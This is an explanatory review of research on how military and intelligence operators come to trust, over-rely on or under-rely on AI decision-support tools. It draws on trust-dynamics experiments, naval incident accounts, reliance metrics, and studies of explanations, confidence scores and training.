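Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, measured how much people's general disposition to trust machines still affects their trust in a particular one after they have some experience with it. They first asked 75 people how far they agreed with statements such as "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to". Each person then looked at 150 pictures and took a 40-round memory test. In each round they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received a suggestion from an algorithm and made a final choice. After learning whether that choice was correct, they rated their trust in the algorithm from 0 to 100. The algorithm was right 70, 80 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the group, but participants knew only that it was imperfect.

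After the last round, average trust was 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups, so people had learned something about how reliable their algorithm was. Disposition still mattered. Among people with equally reliable algorithms, scoring 10 points higher on the first questionnaire was associated with about 4.5 points more final trust. A 10-point increase in reliability was associated with about 13 points more final trust.

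Predicting how a particular person's trust will develop is much harder. Chung and Yang (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics*, had 130 people search drone photographs for threats with the help of an automated detector, then sorted them into three types. Most were "Bayesian decision makers", whose trust followed the detector's results fairly steadily. "Disbelievers" trusted it very little throughout, and the trust of "oscillators" swung widely. On average, disbelievers had expected less from automation beforehand and scored higher on neuroticism.

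Chung and Yang then used seven personal characteristics to predict each person's type, with 70 percent accuracy. But 91 of the 130 participants belonged to the largest group, so assigning everyone to it would also have been 70 percent accurate. The model identified the two smaller groups fairly well, but it would be a poor basis for choosing who works with a detector.

A tool's reputation can also affect operators' trust before the first alert. *Trustable AI*, Dorton and Harper's 2021 article on naval intelligence, quotes an analyst whose new team already used a tool. The analyst trusted the team, which "made me trust the tool a bit before even using it". Relying on colleagues' experience at first is sensible, as long as they used the tool in similar conditions. An analyst who had heard colleagues in Afghanistan praise Maven would have started with too much trust in it in the Philippines,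 where its models did far worse.

### Why a failure costs more than a success earns

In a 1992 experiment summarised by Yang and colleagues, John Lee and Neville Moray asked people to run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days. Participants' trust rose slowly while the pumps worked, then fell sharply on the two trials when a pump failed. Yang and colleagues found the same imbalance when failures were much more frequent. On average, a correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

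The change in trust also depended on how the round ended. The same mistake by the algorithm lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led people to abandon a correct answer, but by only 3.7 when they ignored the advice and were right. Correct advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it led people to correct a wrong answer and by 1.2 when they had already chosen the right one.

If analysts react in the same way, a false launcher alert that someone catches will reduce their trust in the software less than one that leads to a strike on a lorry. This is understandable but unfortunate, because both alerts are equally good evidence about the detector, and learning from the one that was caught does much less harm.

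It is partly reasonable for operators to lose more trust after a failure than they gain after a success, because they learn little from a success when they already expect the system to work. Suppose an analyst doesn't know whether her new software is a good version, right 95 percent of the time, or a poor one, right 75 percent of the time. A correct alert is only 0.95 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, times as likely from the good version. A wrong alert is 0.25 ÷ 0.05, or 5, times as likely from the poor one. She would need about seven correct alerts to make up for one wrong one.

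### A simple model of trust

A short formula can reproduce much of this behaviour:

trust = *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*)

Good experiences add to *a* and bad ones add to *b*. For illustration, suppose the analyst starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, then adds 1 to *a* after each success and 3 to *b* after each failure.

| Experience so far | *a* | *b* | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten successes | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
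| Then one failure | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| Then 18 more successes | 30 | 5 | 0.86 |

After a single failure, the software needs 18 more successes to regain the trust it lost. The same failure would do less damage later on. After 100 successes and no earlier failures, it would lower the analyst's trust from 0.98 to 0.95.

Guo and Yang's *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) describes a model of this kind, which treats a person's trust as a Beta distribution. This is a curve that shows how likely each level of trust between 0 and 1 is, and its average is *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Each person has four values in the model: the starting *a*, the starting *b*, the weight of a success and the weight of a failure.

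Guo and Yang tested a model that predicts trust ratings on data from 39 people who steered four simulated drones and looked for threats in the drones' images. The people had help from an imperfect detector and rated their trust in it after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, the model used the other 38 people's data, the person's own first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models. Guo and Yang had to adapt the older models to the available data, so those models might do better with all the inputs they were designed to use.

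The model also fit less closely when it received trust ratings less often. Its typical error was 0.059 with a rating every second trial and 0.085 with one every 25 trials. Some people didn't fit the pattern at all, including four who reported very low trust almost throughout.

Chung and Yang later fitted the same model to their 130 participants. On average, a failure weighed more than a success (2.57 against 1.64), but among the 91 Bayesian decision makers it weighed slightly less (1.88 against 2.21). The overall average was higher for failures because of the 25 disbelievers, for whom a failure weighed about 15 times as much as a success.

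Even so, a failure would change a typical Bayesian decision maker's trust more than a success would. With that group's average starting values, trust begins at 0.64. A success would raise it by about 0.0022 and a failure would lower it by about 0.0033, because trust above 0.5 is further from 0 than from 1. So people can lose trust faster than they gain it even if they don't give failures extra weight. Yang is an author of all three studies, and it would be useful for other groups to test the model on people doing real work.

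The formula also predicts where trust will settle if the software's performance stays the same. If *r* is the share of successes, *s* the weight of a success and *f* the weight of a failure, then

long-run trust = *r* × *s* ÷ (*r* × *s* + (1 − *r*) × *f*)

With the illustrative weights of 1 and 3, trust in software that is right 90 percent of the time would settle at 0.75, compared with 0.90 if the weights were equal. A lower figure might suit an analyst whose mistakes could kill someone, but nobody can tell from the formula alone whether her trust is well calibrated.

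Guo and Yang's model assumes that a system's ability never changes, but snow would change it. Suppose the analyst has seen 100 alerts, of which 90 were right, and her trust is 0.74. Snow then falls, and only ten of the next 20 alerts are right. Her trust drops to 0.62, although it would settle at 0.25 if the snow stayed. Her trust adjusts more slowly the more experience she has. An analyst with long experience in the desert might therefore need a warning about the snow more than a newcomer would.

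After a failure, designers can also try to influence trust directly. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could send a robot to make deliveries alone or control it by hand. It estimated that long explanations were best at repairing trust after a failure, while denial was best at preventing its loss. The result for denial is a warning that a message can preserve trust the system doesn't deserve. An explanation would help an analyst only if it let her predict when the launcher software would repeat the mistake.

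### False alarms and misses

In this model, every failure adds the same amount to *b*. But a detector can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a real object, and each error gives an analyst reason to change a different habit. After many false alarms, she might stop responding quickly to alerts. After several misses, she might start watching the video herself when the software raises no alert, even if she still responds to every alert. A single trust rating can't show which habit has changed.

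The design of Chung and Yang's experiment shows how far the two can come apart. At each of 100 sites, the detector announced "Danger" or "Clear". Participants could accept this or switch screens to check the photographs, which took time away from a second task, keeping a moving circle on a target. In every group, the detector caught 80 percent of the threats and raised a false alarm at 40 percent of the safe sites. The groups differed in how many sites contained a threat. The last two columns of this table follow from the number of each kind of result:

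| Overall reliability | Sites with a threat | "Danger" alerts that were right | "Clear" messages that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% | 10 | 8 of 44 (18%) | 54 of 56 (96%) |
| 66% | 30 | 24 of 52 (46%) | 42 of 48 (88%) |
| 70% | 50 | 40 of 60 (67%) | 30 of 40 (75%) |

Participants with the least reliable detector could safely have ignored the photographs whenever it announced "Clear", but they needed to check nearly every alert. The most reliable detector's alerts were correct more often, but its "Clear" announcements were correct less often. Someone who knew only that reliability had risen from 62 to 70 percent might have relied more on both the alerts and the "Clear" announcements.

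The results don't show whether participants made this distinction, because participants gave one trust rating for each site, and Chung and Yang's measure of blind following counted unchecked alerts and unchecked "Clear" messages together. Disbelievers, whose distrust was general, checked the photographs for 78 percent of sites, compared with 51 percent among Bayesian decision makers. But they scored worse on the circle task and were not significantly better at finding threats.

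Participants also learned the right answer after every site, whereas an analyst may never find out about a launcher that the software missed. In the model, a miss that nobody discovers adds nothing to *b*. In the earlier snow example, the detector raised 299 false alarms and missed 20 launchers. The analyst would quickly learn to doubt its alerts, but could easily go on trusting it when it reported no launcher.

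Some users have found ways to spot misses. For *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, Dorton and Stanley (2024) interviewed eight people who used AI in high-consequence jobs, half of them in national security. One described the anger when a new version of a system removed the raw data. Users had looked there for faint signals that the AI had missed, when "something’s there but it hasn’t tripped the computer". The change took away the users' evidence about misses, though the developers may have meant to simplify the display.

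Alerts that turn out to be wrong can also make people doubt whoever passes them on, as happened on an American aircraft carrier.

### Accounts from naval intelligence

In the three experiments that Yang worked on, the trials took about an hour or less, the participants' average age was under 25, and mistakes cost them only part of a small bonus. Dorton and Harper instead used the critical incident technique, asking people with experience of intelligence work to describe an event or series of events that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool. The research team then marked which of roughly a dozen factors appeared in each account.

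The 2021 article covers nine accounts from naval intelligence. Four are about gaining trust and five about losing it.

| Factor | Gained trust (of 4) | Lost trust (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Explainability | 3 | 5 |
| Usefulness | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation | 2 | 0 |
| Errors or false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

Explainability, which appears in eight of the nine, means users could understand what the tool was doing, how and why. In one account, a ship's captain couldn't tell whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation advice. In another, people planning a search and rescue put bad data into a tool and didn't understand how it worked well enough to notice the results were wrong. Usefulness could matter just as much to the person doing the job. One analyst said being unable to use a tool would be "a mission failure for me".

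Dorton and Harper also describe an incident on the carrier, which was training off the coast of Virginia before a deployment. While the watch supervisor was briefly away, a junior watchstander reported a dangerous airborne threat to the tactical action officer. The officer nearly sent the crew to battle stations, but then realised that the threat could not be there, given the ship's location, the distance and other intelligence. The report was wrong because the software labelled each track as the most dangerous thing it could not rule out. The watchstander didn't know about this setting, and the software gave no reason for the label.

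The software arguably worked as intended, since a ship's crew might well want a list of the worst possibilities, just as an analyst might choose a low detection threshold to avoid missing launchers. But the watchstander mistook a possibility for an identification. The officer then lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, and they needed nearly half the deployment to regain it through correct reports. The watchstander also became afraid to make decisive calls. An explanation next to the label, or ten minutes of training on the setting, might have prevented all of this.

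A signals intelligence collector had a much better experience with an imperfect tool. The collector knew it was good as a "tipper", which draws attention to a signal, but weak as a classifier, which works out what the signal is. The collector therefore used it to find signals that a person could have missed, and adapted the rest of the work to its weaknesses. Trusting one function rather than the whole system is called specificity, and it led the collector to use the tool where its mistakes did the least harm.

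Analysts who understood the algorithms said they could trust a tool even when it was wrong, because they knew why. One participant thought anyone working in submarine warfare should expect ambiguous information and estimates. Dorton and Harper suggest this might be why nobody mentioned predictability.

The naval accounts were early results from a larger study. Dorton and Harper (2022) published the full results in *A Naturalistic Investigation of Trust, AI, and Intelligence Work*. Explainability and performance were the most prominent factors in gaining or losing trust, and most of the incidents involved at least two factors.

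These accounts are valuable because they come from people who had used the tools at work. But the nine naval accounts were not a random sample, and even if they had been, finding explainability in eight of them would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about half to nearly all. The researchers asked for defining events, which leaves out the hundreds of ordinary shifts when trust may have changed gradually. People may also forget details or reinterpret them once they know how things turned out.

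A factor that people mention isn't necessarily what changed their trust. Many analysts may use and trust tools they can't explain, and have no incident to report. To separate the effects of explanation and performance, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same detector, explain how it works to only one group, and follow both for several months.

### What colleagues and developers do

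Trust can also change because of what other people do with a system. In *Supradyadic Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Dorton (2022) reexamined the full study's 30 incidents, described by 29 people, and found 27 cases of this. "Supradyadic" means involving more than two parties, unlike the usual picture of one user and one machine.

In 17 of the cases, other people influenced the user's trust before the user worked with the system. In ten of these, trust depended on whether users or subject experts had helped to develop the system. MITRE (2024), an American non-profit research organisation, quotes one participant on a tool for intelligence analysis: "We were lucky to have experts or former targeting officers". Others lost trust because the developers understood the mathematics but not the job.

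The remaining seven depended on who had labelled or entered the data. One participant knew that analysts labelling the training data "had to make a call" and could not express doubt or answer "I don't know". This suspicion was reasonable, because a model trained on forced guesses will learn some of them as facts. Maven's users would have had similar reason for doubt, since frustrated volunteers produced labels for it.

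Another seven cases occurred during use. In four of them, trust changed when other people checked the output independently. For example, a second intelligence cell confirmed that a threat the AI had identified was in the area. Two participants lost trust because their colleagues had come to depend on AI and no longer had the expertise to notice its errors. One trusted a system more because a technician across the hallway could fix it quickly.

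The last three cases came after the AI had produced its output. One participant's team needed a month or longer to work out an accurate answer, and by then other people had "latched on" to the AI's early figure. They then had to go back to their bosses and say the figure was wrong. Another participant had no way to report problems to the developers and could only commiserate with colleagues.

Dorton acknowledges that some of these cases might not be about trust. A user who hears that the training data are poor may just have learned something about how well the system will perform. This seems right for the labelling cases, but they are no less important, because operators often know the people behind a system better than they know its error rates. The involvement of former targeting officers is weaker evidence of performance, because it makes a useful design more likely but only testing can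 show whether the detector finds launchers.

These findings also have less independent support than four separate sources would provide. The 2021 article, the 2022 study and Dorton's analysis all draw on the same collection of accounts, and the 2024 list of questions combines those accounts with the eight newer interviews and a public database of AI incidents. *Systemic Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues for more research in natural settings, and accounts from other countries and other research teams would be especially useful.

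### When a team's trust diverges

Teammates who share an automated system may not end up with similar levels of trust in it, even though they influence each other. *Modeling Automation Trust Diffusion in Teams* says researchers have generally assumed that teammates' trust converges, but have typically studied it for only hours or days. The paper's 2026 model, by Renata and Lee, simulates a team over a longer period. Its members take turns using the system, learn from their own experience and talk to each other. In the simulations their trust did not converge, and small differences could lead to quite different outcomes. Renata and Lee say this is consistent with data from human participants.

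The simple formula shows one way this could happen. Two analysts use the same software, and both start with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2. The first alert one of them sees is false, and her trust falls to 0.29. The other sees ten correct alerts, and his trust rises to 0.86. If she then ignores the software, she won't see its later successes and her trust will stay at 0.29. Because of one false alert, they could work side by side for months with him using the software and her ignoring it.

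Talking might help, for instance if he persuaded her to try the system again. But it could also spread a bad experience too widely. If he heard about her false alert from three colleagues and mistook each account for a separate failure, his trust would fall from 0.86 to 0.52.

Renata and Lee suggest that teams on long missions hold structured debriefs or share a display of how the automation has performed. For the launcher software, the display could list every alert that was later confirmed or disproved, along with the weather and terrain, and count each alert once. A new analyst could then judge the software from several hundred results instead of her own first ten. The list would still omit launchers that the software missed without anyone noticing, so the team would also need exercises with hidden vehicles to learn how much to trust the software when it gives no alert.

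## Whether operators' reliance matches the system's performance

Operators can trust a system too much or too little, and both errors have led to deaths. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that output. In 2003, faulty automated identification in the Patriot missile system contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings. These cases don't show how often operators make either error. Measuring that requires many decisions with known answers.

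### Counting good and bad switches

In a typical experiment, a person gives an answer, sees the software's advice and then gives a final answer. Suppose an analyst judges whether each of 100 vehicles is a launcher or a lorry. She would get 70 right on her own, while the software gets 80 right and makes its mistakes independently of hers.

She and the software are then both right about 56 vehicles and both wrong about six. Of the other 38, the software is right about 24 and she is right about 14. Only these 38 test her reliance, because for the rest the software's answer matches the one she has already reached.

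Two rates describe what she does with them:

- Relative AI reliance = times she switches to the right answer ÷ times she was first wrong and the advice was right
- Relative self-reliance = times she keeps the right answer ÷ times she was first right and the advice was wrong

*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) credits these definitions to Schemmer and colleagues. The table applies them to four hypothetical analysts who all start with the same answers.

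| Analyst | Good switches (of 24) | Bad switches (of 14) | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final answers right (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never switches | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | 70 |
| Always switches | 24 | 14 | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Switches at random | 16 | 9 | 67% | 36% | 77 |
| Switches selectively | 23 | 2 | 96% | 86% | 91 |

*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also uses two simpler measures, which would not distinguish the last two analysts. The agreement fraction is the share of final answers that match the system's, and the switch fraction is the share of disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Both analysts switch in 25 of 38 disagreements and end up agreeing with the software on 87 vehicles, but one is right on 77 and the other on 91.

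The analyst who switches at random also does worse than the one who always follows the software. A human check therefore improves accuracy only if the person can tell good advice from bad. If she can't, and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, she should always follow whichever is more accurate, her own judgment or the software, even though always following the software makes her self-reliance zero.

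Researchers have not settled on one way to measure whether operators' reliance matches a system's performance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review, describes three main approaches and finds limited research on how valid they are across fields. Measurement is also difficult in practice because analysts usually see the software's box and label before they form their own view, so there is no initial answer to compare with their final one. A unit could collect initial answers by hiding the labels on a small sample of images.

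### What questionnaires miss

Operators' own reports of how far they rely on a system may be only a rough guide to their behavior, though they are much easier to collect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported more reliance on an AI followed its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.43, which means their answers accounted for about 18 percent of the variation in how often they agreed with it.

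Even a questionnaire that predicted behaviour perfectly would not show whether an analyst uses the software well. The random and selective analysts could both truthfully report that they switch to its answer in about two disagreements out of three. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to compare their decisions with the correct answers.

### Friendly and enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The survey described the adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still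 in testing, but in both cases chance determined whether the recommendation was right.

People with very little knowledge or experience of AI had an estimated 20 percent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The estimate rose to 25 percent for people with somewhat more and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. But they counted every change, including from a wrong answer to a right one, so the peak could also partly reflect people correcting more of their mistakes.

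Kahn and colleagues separated the two in a later experiment with cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. In May 2025, 236 of the 529 invited cadets completed the same task. The comparison group was 702 people from the nine-country study who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis covers the easier aircraft, for which participants could check the advice against a guide.

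| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice, raw count | 143 of 1,592 (9.0%) | 20 of 516 (3.9%) |
| Chance of following wrong AI advice, adjusted | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, yet the two groups' trust scores were almost the same. The adjusted figures take account of age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are about twice the raw figures, mainly because they cover only trials with wrong advice, whereas the raw totals are close to the expected number of easier trials with any AI advice. The 95 percent ranges are 15.0 to 21.3 percent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 percent for the cadets, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

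Kahn and colleagues call the third row algorithm aversion and conclude that cadets were as prone to it as everyone else. That interpretation is doubtful. About half the trials should have had correct advice, so the row's figure of 45 percent of all trials would mean that people rejected nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of them had probably given the right answer already and had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that this measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

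Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training probably contributed to the cadets' advantage, but they say they can't prove it, and there are several other possible explanations.

Skill is the most obvious explanation. The public got 52 percent of the practice aircraft right, about what guessing would produce. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by following an adviser, but a cadet who is right three times in four has good reason to keep her answer. Adjusting for practice scores only partly accounts for skill, because five aircraft give a rough measure of it.

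The cadets also knew more about AI, but this gives little support to the training explanation, because in the same statistical model a person's AI background did not predict whether they followed wrong advice. The groups differed in other ways too. The public answered in 2022, before ChatGPT became widely known, and came from nine countries. Fewer than half of them were men, compared with 72 percent of the cadets. The cadets were also volunteers, who may be more conscientious than those who ignored the invitation.

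To isolate the effect of training, the academy could randomly assign some cadets to take an AI course before the test and others to take it afterwards. Testing them over a longer period would also help. The survey took about 12 minutes, nobody could be hurt, and half the advice was wrong, whereas a watchstander may work for months with a system that is nearly always right. The experiment also didn't test whether people fail to act when the software misses something.

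Describing an adviser as well tested affected cadets more than the public, which is less reassuring than Kahn and colleagues suggest. Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 percent when it was described as still in testing, while the public switched at almost the same rate in both cases. (The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates, but the cadets' rate is lower than the public's there too.) It is reasonable to give more weight to a tested system, but the "tested" adviser in this experiment was no more accurate, so an unjustified claim of testing could mislead cadets more than civilians.

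### Trainee officers who ignored the labels

Automation bias is not inevitable, even when people have only seconds to decide. In 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy short videos of a stranger approaching or walking past friendly soldiers (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). For each video, the officers decided whether to shoot. Some videos had labels like those from an object detector, and some of these labels were wrong.

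Neither correct nor incorrect labels had a statistically significant effect on the officers' decisions, even though officers made many mistakes that correct labels could have helped them avoid. In one set of sharper videos, the published estimates imply that officers were right about nine times in ten when the stranger held a rifle, but only about three times in ten when he held a camera.

Dobos and colleagues had told the officers that labels could be wrong, which may have led them to ignore the labels. The officers could also see the stranger for themselves, and might have paid more attention to software that found someone they had overlooked. With 81 participants, the study can't rule out a modest effect, but it shows that soldiers don't automatically defer to labels on a screen.

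### A scorecard for intelligence software

The Multisource AI Scorecard Table, or MAST, is a tool for judging software by the standards that American intelligence agencies apply to their analysts' reports. It has nine criteria, including whether the system identifies its sources, expresses uncertainty, considers alternatives and makes accurate judgements. Each receives a score from 1 to 4, so the total runs from 9 to 36.

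In *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023), Salehi, Ba and colleagues built two mock systems to test the scorecard. One compared a traveller's face with an identity photograph, and the other summarised documents about a fictional terrorist threat. Each system had a basic version and a version with features designed to score well, such as details of the training data or access to the original documents. 146 airport security officers used the first system, and 23 intelligence analysts used the second.

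| Measure | Face matching, basic | Face matching, high-scoring | Summaries, basic | Summaries, high-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAST score (9 to 36) | 21.0 | 26.5 | 19.9 | 27.8 |
| Trust, first questionnaire | 4.18 | 4.62 | 4.42 | 5.11 |
| Performance | 75% correct | 77% correct | 3.33 (report score) | 2.82 (report score) |

Participants trusted the high-scoring versions more, although the difference on this questionnaire was statistically significant only for face matching. The high-scoring versions did not significantly improve performance. Analysts with the high-scoring summary tool wrote slightly worse reports on average, though this could easily be chance with so few people. Salehi and colleagues suggest that some analysts may have misread a chart in which larger bubbles stood for more normal topics, not more important ones.

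In the face-matching study, trained officers using the algorithm did about as well as the algorithm alone. Their final accuracy was 77 percent. The algorithm was right in more than 95 percent of the easy cases and around 60 percent of the difficult ones, which averages to about 78 percent because there were equal numbers of each.

People who gave a system a high MAST score also tended to report high trust in it. This is weak evidence that the scorecard measures trustworthiness, because the same people completed both forms after using the system, and a good overall impression would raise both scores. Salehi and colleagues did not test whether trust matched performance. MAST looks useful as a checklist that could help designers and buyers notice, for example, that a system doesn't name its sources. But before relying on a high score, a unit would still need to measure how often operators switch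 to the system's answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

### Explanations that make advice easier to accept

Knowing why the software raised an alert might help an operator spot its mistakes. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, tested this with software that looks for cyberattacks on drones' communications. The 57 participants had experience with AI, but the study doesn't report that any of them operated drones. They reviewed 20 alerts, of which the software had judged 14 correctly and six wrongly.

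One group saw only the software's verdict. A second had a dashboard that showed which data had most influenced the verdict, how the data would have to differ to change it, and what would happen if the user altered a value. A third could get the same information by asking a chatbot.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
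| Relative AI reliance | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Relative self-reliance | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Explanations from both the chatbot and the dashboard made people more willing to accept correct advice, but much less likely to keep a correct answer when the software was wrong. The chatbot group did barely better than the 70 percent they would have got right by accepting all the software's advice, even though they rated the chatbot's explanations slightly more useful than the dashboard group rated theirs. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that fluent answers may have discouraged people from checking the data.

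The groups had only 19 people each, and each person saw only six wrong verdicts, which left few chances to show self-reliance. The published tests show that the three groups differed overall but don't compare the dashboard directly with the chatbot. The difference between those two is therefore tentative.

Other experiments have found a similar imbalance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could be chance. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance was higher with explanations containing examples than with explanations listing features. The explanations with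 examples also reduced self-reliance compared with no explanation. The review *Explain To Decide* (2023) describes a study in which explanations affected relative AI reliance but had no significant effect on self-reliance.

Explanations therefore seem to make people more likely to accept advice, but do less to help them reject it. This effect would be useful where the launcher software usually outperforms the analyst, but dangerous in snow. Seeing the original image would probably help her more than further explanation from the software.

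### Confidence scores

A confidence score could help an analyst decide when to switch to the software's answer, as long as high scores go with correct answers. Suppose that, of the 38 vehicles on which she and the software disagree, the software gives high scores on 20 and is right on 18 of them, but gives low scores on the other 18 and is right on only six. If she switches only when the score is high, she is right on 86 of the 100 vehicles, compared with 80 if she always follows the software.

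Suppose that after snowfall the score no longer distinguishes the software's correct answers from its wrong ones, though its overall accuracy hasn't changed. Using the same rule, she would judge about 76 vehicles correctly, fewer than if she ignored the score and always followed the software. This would be a particular danger with systems like the Air Force program that was "confidently wrong" about missiles.

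The studies of the two mock systems and the drone alerts don't establish how well confidence scores work in practice. The high-scoring face matcher displayed a confidence score, but it had many other extra features, so the score's effect can't be isolated. The score also depended on how far the measured difference between two faces was from a threshold, not on how often past decisions with that score had been right. Nguyen and colleagues included verdicts that were confident and wrong so that participants couldn't rely on confidence alone. A unit should therefore test a score in its own conditions before displaying it, and withdraw it if those conditions change.

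### Why steady accuracy can increase automation bias

People tend to check a system less when it rarely fails. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The varying systems were presumably also less accurate on average, so this comparison doesn't show whether consistency or accuracy made the difference.

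As a system improves, analysts find fewer errors for the time they spend checking. If a check takes three minutes, an analyst will find an error after about 15 minutes of checking when one alert in five is wrong, but after about five hours when one in 100 is wrong. On a busy shift she will probably start to skip checks. She will also have less practice in recognising wrong alerts.

A more reliable system can be safer even if its operators are less watchful. Suppose a system gets 80 percent of 1,000 alerts right and its watchful operators catch 70 percent of its mistakes, missing 60. If a second system gets 99 percent of the same number right, its operators will miss only nine mistakes even if they are complacent and catch just 10 percent. The second arrangement is much safer as long as the system stays that accurate. But if snow cuts its accuracy to 80 percent and its operators keep their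 old habits, they will miss 180 mistakes per 1,000 alerts.

A force with a very accurate detector therefore needs to watch for changes in the detector's performance more than it needs to make operators suspicious of every alert. It could also keep operators in practice by planting a few false alerts, recorded separately so that nobody acts on them.

### Training on failures and checking independently

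Training could show operators such failures before they meet them on duty. In *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023) recommend teaching personnel about the limits of both AI and their own judgement, monitoring operators as well as software, and introducing new systems gradually. Two of the three writers were serving American officers, one in the Air Force and one in the Navy.

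Their article is a commentary, and most of its evidence comes from cars and aviation. For example, drivers with anti-lock brakes tended to drive faster and closer to the vehicle ahead. Analysts might similarly check less if given a better detector. The article reports no trial showing that military operators rely on AI more appropriately after training on its failures.

The other evidence for this remedy is also indirect. Lyell and Coiera's finding suggests that experiencing failures can keep people alert, and the West Point results are compatible with a benefit from training. The Australian experiment suggests a possible drawback, since officers told that labels could be wrong made no detectable use of the correct ones. Instructors should therefore teach where a system fails, not only that it fails. An analyst could practise on images from deserts, forests and snow, learn the right answers,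 and later take a test that measures both reliance rates.

The evidence for independent checks is somewhat stronger. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Salehi and colleagues designed both versions of the face-matching system to ask officers for their own judgement before showing the algorithm's, because they had found in earlier work that this could increase accuracy.

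In the launcher example, the analyst would label all 100 vehicles before seeing the software's answers. A second analyst could then use another sensor to check the 38 vehicles on which the first analyst and the software disagreed. If the second analyst labeled all 38 correctly, the team would be right about 94 vehicles and wrong only about the six that both the first analyst and the software had mislabeled. But if the first analyst saw the software's labels before deciding, she might accept some of its 14 wrong answers, and the second analyst would not check those vehicles.

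The method requires somebody to judge every vehicle without help, which uses up much of the time the software was meant to save. It is most practical for target nominations, where decisions are fewer and each mistake is more serious. For cues that only steer a camera, a random sample would probably be enough to show whether operators' reliance still matches the system's performance.

### Whether fit matters more than reliability

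All these measures assume that someone eventually learns the right answer. Pfaff (2026), who directs a research department at the U.S. Army War College, argues in *From Reliability to Fit* that this assumption holds for some military AI but not for the systems that will matter most to commanders. Pfaff accepts that reliability is a reasonable standard for software that classifies vehicles, because people can check its output and retrain it. But nobody can check in advance whether a plan will work or what an enemy intends. Even the outcome may not show whether a plan was good, since the best available plan can fail and a bad one can succeed by luck.

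He also argues that better AI can make people less capable of supervising it, since they pay less attention and lose their skills. He therefore wants forces to judge the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures by how well it fits its environment. He describes three kinds of fit:

- Representational fit is how well the arrangement detects relevant information and presents it clearly, at an acceptable cost.
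- Inferential fit is how well it produces plausible explanations that take account of the context and can guide action.
- Adaptive fit is how well it supports timely decisions and revises its understanding as new evidence arrives.

Pfaff's monograph *Fighting with Data* (2026) gives an example in which software flags a group of armoured vehicles because their spacing suits neither attack nor defence. Soldiers suspect that the group is a feint or is guarding something valuable, such as an air-defence unit. They direct the software to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would support either explanation, and revise their view as evidence comes in. The flag's value depends on what the soldiers do next, because the flag alone is not a conclusion that can be judged right or wrong.

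The experiments support the idea that the arrangement matters. Nguyen and colleagues gave all three groups the same verdicts, yet one group was right 62 percent of the time and another 74 percent. Testing the software alone would not have revealed this difference or shown that trained officers added almost nothing to the face-matching algorithm.

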